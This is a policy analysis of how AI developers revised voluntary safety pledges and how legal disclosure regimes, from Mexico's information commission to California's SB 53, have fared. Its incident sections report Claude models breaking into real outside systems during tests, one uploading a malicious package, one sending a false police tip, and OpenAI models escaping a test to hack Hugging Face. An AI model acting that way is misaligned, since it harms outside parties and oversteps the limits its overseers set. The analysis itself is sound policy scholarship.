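Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, between September 2023 and July 2026. The latest is version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026). The company posts earlier versions alongside the current one, so changes in wording are unusually easy to trace.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes wording that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew the safety measures. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still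 called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It instead separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

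At the same time, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal models that add significant risk. Each report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. This goes further than the White House pledge, which doesn't cover internal models. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and to report whether it met them. By April it had met two, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

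Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause dangerous AI development was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

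Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, when it already had powerful competitors. By 2026, however, the promise was closer to placing a real burden on the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to identify certain risks from models pursuing their own goals and to show how it had dealt with them. The timing fits time inconsistency well. The effect of a lead is less clear, because Anthropic rose from a small start-up to one of the top developers over the same period in which its models became more dangerous.

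Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had pushed for the change for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressing that the views were his own. He expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

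Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change abandons previous commitments, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was "very much such an explicit commitment" and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky is right that the written policy contained an exception, but recruits and supporters respond to how staff describe a promise. If staff described this one as firm, Anthropic had already benefited from a firm promise by the time it relied on the exception.

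### Is a promise to disclose a fair exchange?

Dropping the promise to pause did not by itself deprive outsiders of information, because that promise did not concern disclosure. The new policy may even make Anthropic's disclosures more candid. Under the old one, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to delay a product, which gave it a reason to conclude that the model had fallen just short. If such a finding no longer stops a release, the company has less reason to avoid it.

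The old promise was itself useful information, though, because outsiders knew in advance what Anthropic would do in a given situation. Anyone who learned that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could say that the company had broken its word. A reader who disagrees with the reasoning in a Risk Report has no such rule to cite. Even if the report's contents are alarming, the company has kept its promise as long as the report comes out on time and meets the policy's requirements.

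Anthropic may redact its reports to protect its intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, or to meet legal obligations. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The company's own leaders, or the trust that helps oversee it, decide whether redactions are significant.

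When that review happens, its terms are demanding. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see an almost complete report, and publish their opinion of both its reasoning and its redactions. In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the trust request a review and approve the reviewers. Overall, the exchange probably lets outsiders learn more about Anthropic's models but hold the company to less.

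One clause becomes stricter as Anthropic's position improves. The company promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A leader gives up less by waiting when nobody is close behind, so this promise is more credible than an unconditional one. But Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and with OpenAI and Google so close, the condition may never be met.

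Anthropic has a good record on smaller promises, though it loosened one after missing a deadline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly stronger model, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 the following February. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests, due every three months, three days late. It then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and few companies would have disclosed a three-day delay.

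### The same retreat elsewhere

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Those pledges overlap with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control, so the retreat affects that promise too.

The institute is an advocacy body. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the seven outside experts who graded the companies share its concerns. The index also considers whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Its grades should therefore be read with caution, but its finding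 on pauses needs less, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, also partly replaces a promise to act with a promise to disclose, since it lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

The four companies that backed away from commitments to pause received the index's four best grades for sharing information, which the finding does not cover. Mistral, which ranked last overall, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls.

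### Who may test the models

Developers have kept their pledges to give access to their models less reliably than their pledges to publish. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

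Leading developers later did let the institute test models before release. In June 2026, Anthropic said the institute was among the bodies that had spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to find their weaknesses (Quartz, 2026). But Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences with relaxed safeguards, which launched on 1 September for approved partners only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

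Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a related worry in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

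A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, so that the government could secure US systems first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official who said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That can't be quite right, because the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

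Anthropic had particular reason to be cautious. In June the government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the end of the month. After that, it may well have kept foreign testers out without waiting for a formal order.

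The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

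Anthropic's competitive position explains little of this episode, which involved a government's power over the companies in its territory. OpenAI was in a similar position and gave the institute access in the same week, and the obstacle went away when the American government changed its mind. The Seoul text would not have helped the British either, since it calls for companies to share sensitive details with their home governments, which in Anthropic's case is the American government.

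A dispute at OpenAI concerned outsiders' access to information through the company's staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

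Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages to METR and the rules the researchers supposedly broke. A company can have good reasons to punish staff who mishandle secrets. But evaluators rely on conversations with staff, and employees who believe colleagues lost their jobs over such conversations will probably say less. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI could therefore keep all its published promises about outside testing while evaluators learn less from its staff.

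### Bad news that companies published

Leading developers have also disclosed embarrassing information. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the faulty set-up, judging that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

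In October the company disclosed more cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the tip for part of that time, so the delay may reflect poor monitoring more than reluctance to disclose.

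These reports count against the idea that leaders hide whatever makes them look bad. They also fit the theory of unravelling, because staying silent would have been a serious risk when the owners of the affected systems had their own records and might have traced the intrusions. Such a report also tells a competitor little that would help it build a better model. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

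Anthropic's system cards have kept growing, to hundreds of pages in 2026. Few people will read a whole card, but specialists can find unflattering results there that a summary would omit.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The disclosure was surprising because no pledge required it, and developers usually guard such figures because they show how fast a company is improving. METR used them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Publishing the figures advertised OpenAI's progress without revealing its methods to competitors, but it also gave outsiders evidence of a sudden acceleration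 that they could not have measured from finished products.

### Where the pledges stand

The table sorts the main pledges by what happened to them. Anthropic's break with the British testers has its own row because the company interrupted a practice when its government wanted it to.

| Outcome | Pledge | Developer and date | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, by February 2025 | Three leaders and a challenger |
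| Kept | Report on a major new model (Gemini 3 Pro) | Google, November 2025 | At or near the top |
| Kept | Report on sabotage risk in models stronger than Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Among the leaders |
| Kept late | Report on Deep Research | OpenAI, February 2025 | Leader |
| Kept late | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, April 2025 | At or near the top |
| Interrupted | Access for British testers | Anthropic, September 2026 | Among the leaders |
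| Reworded | Test models every three months | Anthropic, October 2024 | Close to the lead |
| Reworded | Require set safeguards whatever competitors do | OpenAI, April 2025 | Among the leaders |
| Dropped | Pause unilaterally if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic, February 2026 | Among the leaders |
| Not kept | Publish a safety framework | Zhipu, still missing in mid-2026 | Challenger |

Leading companies' pledges have met with almost every outcome, so the burden of keeping a pledge predicts what happens to it better than the company's position does. Safety reports take staff time and may cause some embarrassment, but leaders have mostly published theirs, though sometimes late. A company that pauses could lose its lead, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before it ever had to carry it out.

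## Which legal duties to disclose have survived hostile incumbents?

A company can drop a voluntary pledge whenever publishing becomes too damaging. A legal duty removes that choice and adds a penalty, but it depends on governments, which may dislike openness as much as companies do. Some disclosure laws have survived governments' opposition. All 27 federal agencies that testified on the US freedom of information bill in 1965 opposed it, according to Berliner, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it the next year despite hating the idea. In 1974 Congress strengthened the Act over President Gerald Ford's veto. Mexico's system, which gave its regulator far more power, lasted about two decades.

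### How a disclosure law acquires defenders

Berliner explains the survival of information laws in two stages. In the first, a law writes openness into rules and procedures that are hard to weaken later. A decree lacks this protection. Argentina's lower house passed an information law after the 2002 economic crisis, but the Senate blocked it once the political parties had regained their standing. For more than a decade the country relied instead on a presidential decree that any president could have revoked.

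In the second stage, officials apply the law until it becomes routine. Agency staff handle most requests and presume that records are open, so few decisions reach a minister. Many laws never reach this stage. Angola didn't implement its law, and Zimbabwe's government used its 2002 law to harass journalists. In Bulgaria, campaigners helped make the law routine by taking refusals to court. A former head of the country's top administrative court thanked them because they "made the court think over and apply the law".

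*Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, argues that disclosure systems tend to get narrower if left alone. The burden falls on a few disclosers, who know exactly what they lose, while the benefits are spread among many users, so the disclosers have more reason to lobby. A system can improve with age if users rely on the information for decisions they already make, and if some disclosers gain from being compared with others.

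Los Angeles County's restaurant grading rule meets both conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display the letter grade from their last hygiene inspection, which diners see while choosing where to eat. An A attracts customers, so the owner of a restaurant that has one has a reason to want competitors with lower grades to display theirs.

### Mexico's powerful but isolated commission

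Mexico passed its information law in 2002 and set up a commission to enforce it. It added the right to information to its constitution in 2007, and a 2015 law extended the system to every level of government, state-owned companies and political parties. The commission, by then known as the INAI, could fine bodies that disobeyed it, and they had almost no way to appeal its rulings.

The commission used these powers well. *Lessons From the Dissolution of Mexico's Information Commission* (Michener, Nieto Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports that public bodies resolved over 95% of requests on time and refused only 2% on the grounds that the records were classified. About three in four appeals against refusals succeeded. The commission's rulings helped expose a fraud in which officials laundered over $340 million through contracts with public universities. Later rulings helped journalists investigate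 the food agency Segalmex, which lost more than $580 million to embezzlement under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who had promised to end corruption.

López Obrador attacked the commission 111 times at his morning press conferences between December 2018 and June 2024. His government also weakened it in practical ways:

- It cut the commission's budget by more than 25% in real terms.
- It left vacancies unfilled until the commission had too few members to issue rulings. The Supreme Court ordered the Senate to fill them, but the Senate kept delaying.
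- In 2023 it classified all data on its largest infrastructure projects, worth more than $36.8 billion, as a matter of national security.
- Once a bill to abolish the commission was before Congress, it told federal agencies to delay or ignore requests.

Mexico's Congress dissolved the commission that enforced disclosure rules in November 2024, under President Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor and ally. A new law in March 2025 kept most of the old rules on what public bodies must publish but assigned federal enforcement to an agency inside a ministry, so the body that decides disputes over federal records now answers to the government that holds them. The army and the National Guard now largely supervise themselves.

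Michener and colleagues argue that the commission had too few defenders. Its main users were journalists and campaigners, and the share of Mexicans who had ever requested information fell from nearly 6% in 2016 to 3.6% in 2019. It exposed many scandals, but prosecutors punished few of the culprits, so the public saw little benefit. The commission received only 0.06% of the federal budget, but it spent some of that on lavish conferences, and its members handed out jobs as political favours. Both practices made it easier for López Obrador to call it an expensive club for the elite.

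In 2018 the commission started teaching poorer communities to use the law. Residents of one neighbourhood in Nuevo León used information requests to get the authorities to spray against mosquitoes, and dengue cases fell. In Jalisco, two women in prison obtained legal documents, appealed and had their sentences reduced. But by 2022 the programme's workshops had reached only 2,931 people in a country of about 130 million.

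The four researchers know the commission well, since one served on its advisory board and another was a transparency commissioner in Mexico City. They concede that the simplest explanation for its end is a hostile governing party with an overwhelming majority. That party, Morena, won 73% of the seats in the lower house in 2024 with 55% of the vote. Wider public use probably wouldn't have saved the commission. Nearly everyone in Mexico relies on the electoral institute, which issues the identity card that most adults carry. The institute still exists, but Michener and colleagues say that López Obrador's administration gradually took it over.

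Mexico's experience complicates Berliner's first stage. How hard it is to revoke a law depends on how many votes a government has as well as on where the rule is written. The commission gained powers under presidents without a majority in Congress and lost them under a party that could amend the constitution. This fits the evidence on why parties pass information laws and suggests that even constitutional protection can fail when one party wins by a large enough margin.

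### Factory pollution reports

The US toxic release inventory had weaker legal protection but survived. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must put the figures in a public database. Residents can sue a factory that fails to report.

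Shortly before the first figures on factories' toxic releases came out, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. The economist James Hamilton found that the share prices of companies in the data fell when journalists got it in 1989. By the factories' own estimates, releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall came from changes in how factories counted, but the figures gave companies a public target and let the cleaner ones show they were improving.

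In December 2006, under President George W. Bush, the EPA loosened the chemical reporting rules to reduce paperwork. A factory could already name a chemical without giving quantities if it produced no more than 500 pounds of it as waste in a year. The EPA raised the limit to 5,000 pounds for most chemicals, provided the factory released no more than 2,000 pounds of that into the environment. Congress's auditors estimated that more than 3,500 factories would no longer have to give any details. Twelve states sued. In March 2009, after Democrats had won the presidency and kept Congress, a spending law restored the old limits.

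The looser rule applied to only two years of reports. The statute protected the inventory by letting the EPA adjust the forms but not abolish the inventory itself. The wide range of people who used the figures, including state officials, firefighters and local newspapers, also helped protect it. The EPA had wanted factories to report every other year, but it dropped that plan after strong opposition. The law and these users limited the damage while a hostile administration was in office, but reversing it required an election.

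### Company accounts

Federal securities law has required listed American companies to publish accounts since the 1930s. They must file audited accounts every year and less detailed ones every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews these filings, and shareholders who lose money because of a false statement can sue.

Corporate financial disclosure meets Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions better than almost any other system. Investors use accounts in decisions they already make, and a profitable company can raise money more cheaply if buyers trust its figures. Its managers therefore have a reason to want weaker rivals to publish too. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tightened the rules in 2002, requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and making it a crime, punishable by prison, to knowingly certify false ones.

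Newer disclosure requirements have been less secure. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose the risks they face from climate change. It suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits, and in March 2025, under President Donald Trump, it stopped defending the rule in court. No company had yet reported under the rule, so no investor had come to rely on it. In September 2025 Trump called for half-yearly reports in place of quarterly ones, but companies would still have to publish audited annual accounts.

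A company can also end its duty to publish accounts by going private, as Twitter did after Elon Musk bought all its shares in 2022. Most large public companies don't do this, because they would have to find private investors to replace the public ones. An AI developer usually loses nothing comparable when it shortens its system cards.

### California's law on AI

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, demands more of developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations once their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers above that revenue threshold must write, publish and obey a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers of equally large models with less revenue need only publish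 basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

It also fixes several weaknesses in the voluntary pledges. A company must publish its safety summary by the time it releases the model, so a three-week delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could now bring a fine. Google might argue that the release was experimental, since the law exempts access given mainly to evaluate a model, but it would have to persuade the state's attorney general. The law also covers models that a company gives only to selected customers. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders no longer have to compare versions to discover a change.

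The law doesn't stop a company from lowering its standards, though. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. The promise to pause that it dropped that February was in the voluntary policy. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it.

Much of what companies must report stays secret. They must send California's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law exempts all these reports from the state's public records act. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without naming companies. Companies may also redact public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why. The law doesn't require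 them to disclose a model's size, training data or computing power, which are the subjects leading developers are most secretive about.

The maximum fine under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. They also made assessments of internal models confidential and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

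In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply. Its narrower definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so a serious break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside it.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It is unusual for a market leader to seek a stricter duty to disclose. The company may have become more worried about its models. It also had less to lose from a stricter law, because its own incident was already public and competitors would have to report theirs. This second motive illustrates how companies that disclose can benefit when everyone else must disclose too.

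In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The group could not have made the accusation if the framework had not been published, but only the attorney general can sue over it.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain superiors. Those recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October.

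*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules while AI is changing too fast for detailed ones. It also warns that California still needs better ways to check what companies say. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, but people without such ties also support the approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

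### New York's version and the threat from Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers reportedly agreed to changes she wanted, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that replaced it closely follows California's law and drops the ban. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the new maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million.

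New York is stricter than California in a few ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a dedicated office in New York's financial regulator by the day the law takes effect. But the definition of an incident is the same as California's, the reports are equally closed to the public, and the office's first yearly summary isn't due until 2028.

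New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce AI laws (StateScoop, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). Staffing will matter a great deal, because a legal duty to disclose may go unenforced. US law allows heavy fines for failing to post drug trial results, but officials have never imposed one.

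Washington has tried to stop the states from making such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI rules just over a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The national framework that the White House (2026) proposed had not become law by July 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027, so any federal ban would have to contend with another state.

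### Europe's code of practice

The European Union imposes its duties through the AI Act, and the code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary guide to meeting them. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which neither California's nor New York's law requires. They must also keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

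Under the code's safety chapter, these developers should send their frameworks and risk reports to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator learns much more than the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

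European fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The gap between European and American fines grows with a company's size. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The European maximum for the larger developer is $600 million. California's penalty therefore shrinks relative to revenue as a company becomes more powerful, just when the theory predicts that the company will save more by breaking its promises.

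The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing its rules on high-risk uses of AI, but did not change the start date for general-purpose models. Mistral was well behind the leading companies when it signed the request, so companies without a market lead can also want to delay disclosure rules.

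### The White House accord

Federal disclosure duties have been much easier to remove. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before this reporting had become routine. In June 2026 he signed an order that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as a full circle. It created a review of models before their release, but the review is voluntary.

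On 29 September Trump signed a broader voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

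The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

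The timetable is the only item on this list that a company must announce. It doesn't have to publish its auditor's findings, its internal standards or its board committee's conclusions. An outsider may soon be able to confirm that all six companies have auditors without learning what the auditors found. By contrast, a listed company must publish its financial auditor's opinion along with its accounts.

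Private audits could still improve safety if a bad result had consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools would include a duty to fix faults and a way to tell others about failed checks. OpenAI has backed a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to give outside evaluators access. This would at least stop companies from withdrawing access when it became inconvenient.

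### What a stock listing extracts

Anthropic had to disclose more when it applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. That September it had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic added in the filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, and that engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Investors want such figures as evidence of productivity, but the figures also matter to anyone worried about AI that speeds up its own development.

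The filing also set out who will control the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a trust elects most of the board, while a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do. It lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Anthropic's safety pledges did not require it to publish these terms, which help show who could change the pledges.

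Anthropic provided this information because it wanted investors' money and securities law did not let it sell shares to the public without filing. A company is liable for important false statements in such a document even if it made them by mistake, and its directors and bankers can be liable too. This arrangement also avoids much of the time inconsistency that undermines voluntary promises, because a listed company must keep reporting after it has the money.

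Securities law requires listed companies to disclose only what matters to investors. A company may give only a general warning about a risk that would fall mainly on the public, and it can usually keep its training methods secret. Its filings are therefore a good source of information about revenue, spending and control, but a poor substitute for safety reports.

The table compares the designs. The older ones have faced at least one hostile government, while the AI laws are too new to have been fully tested.

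| Design | Who can change the rule | Who checks | What a breach costs | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's information commission | A party with enough votes to amend the constitution | The commission, until 2024; now mostly the bodies that hold the records | Fines | Dissolved in November 2024 |
| Toxic release inventory | Congress; the EPA can adjust the details | The EPA and residents who sue | Daily fines | Loosened in 2006, restored in 2009 |
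| Company accounts | Congress and the SEC | Auditors, the SEC and shareholders | Lawsuits, fines and sometimes prison | Core duties have lasted since the 1930s |
| Biden's AI order | The president alone | Federal officials | No fine of its own | Revoked after 15 months |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | The attorney general and the emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation | In force, but did not cover the Hugging Face break-in |
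| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Softened before its start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU lawmakers for the Act; the code is easier to revise | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
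| White House accord | The White House and the companies | Auditors whom the companies hire | Nothing beyond reputation | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

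## Can an organisation bind itself to stay open?

An organisation can try to bind itself without any law, by giving up something it can't take back or by giving other people the power to stop it from breaking its promise. These measures usually cover less than the promise it announces.

### Licences and scattered copyright

People who have a copy of open-source code can generally rely on the licence's permissions permanently, as long as they obey its terms. But the copyright holder hasn't promised to write another version, or to release the next one on the same terms. Programmers could fork the last open versions of Terraform and Redis, but they couldn't stop the companies from releasing later versions under more restrictive licences.

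To close the next version of its software, a company needs the right to relicense all the code in it, including whatever outsiders wrote. Many companies get this right by requiring outsiders to sign a contributor agreement before accepting their work. Under a permissive licence such as BSD, the company doesn't need an agreement, because anyone may include the code in a closed product. Redis used the BSD licence, so it could change its terms even though outsiders had made more than half of the previous year's commits.

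Linux, the free operating-system kernel that runs most of the world's servers, would be very hard to close. Its licence, version 2 of the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to offer the source code on the same terms, and its contributors keep the copyright in what they write. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported an offer of $50,000 for the right to take a release of the kernel private. The seller would have needed the consent of hundreds or thousands of copyright holders, and LWN thought almost no one could even find them all. The number of people who could refuse keeps growing, since more than 1,000 developers from over 100 companies can take part in a typical three-month development cycle, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction*.

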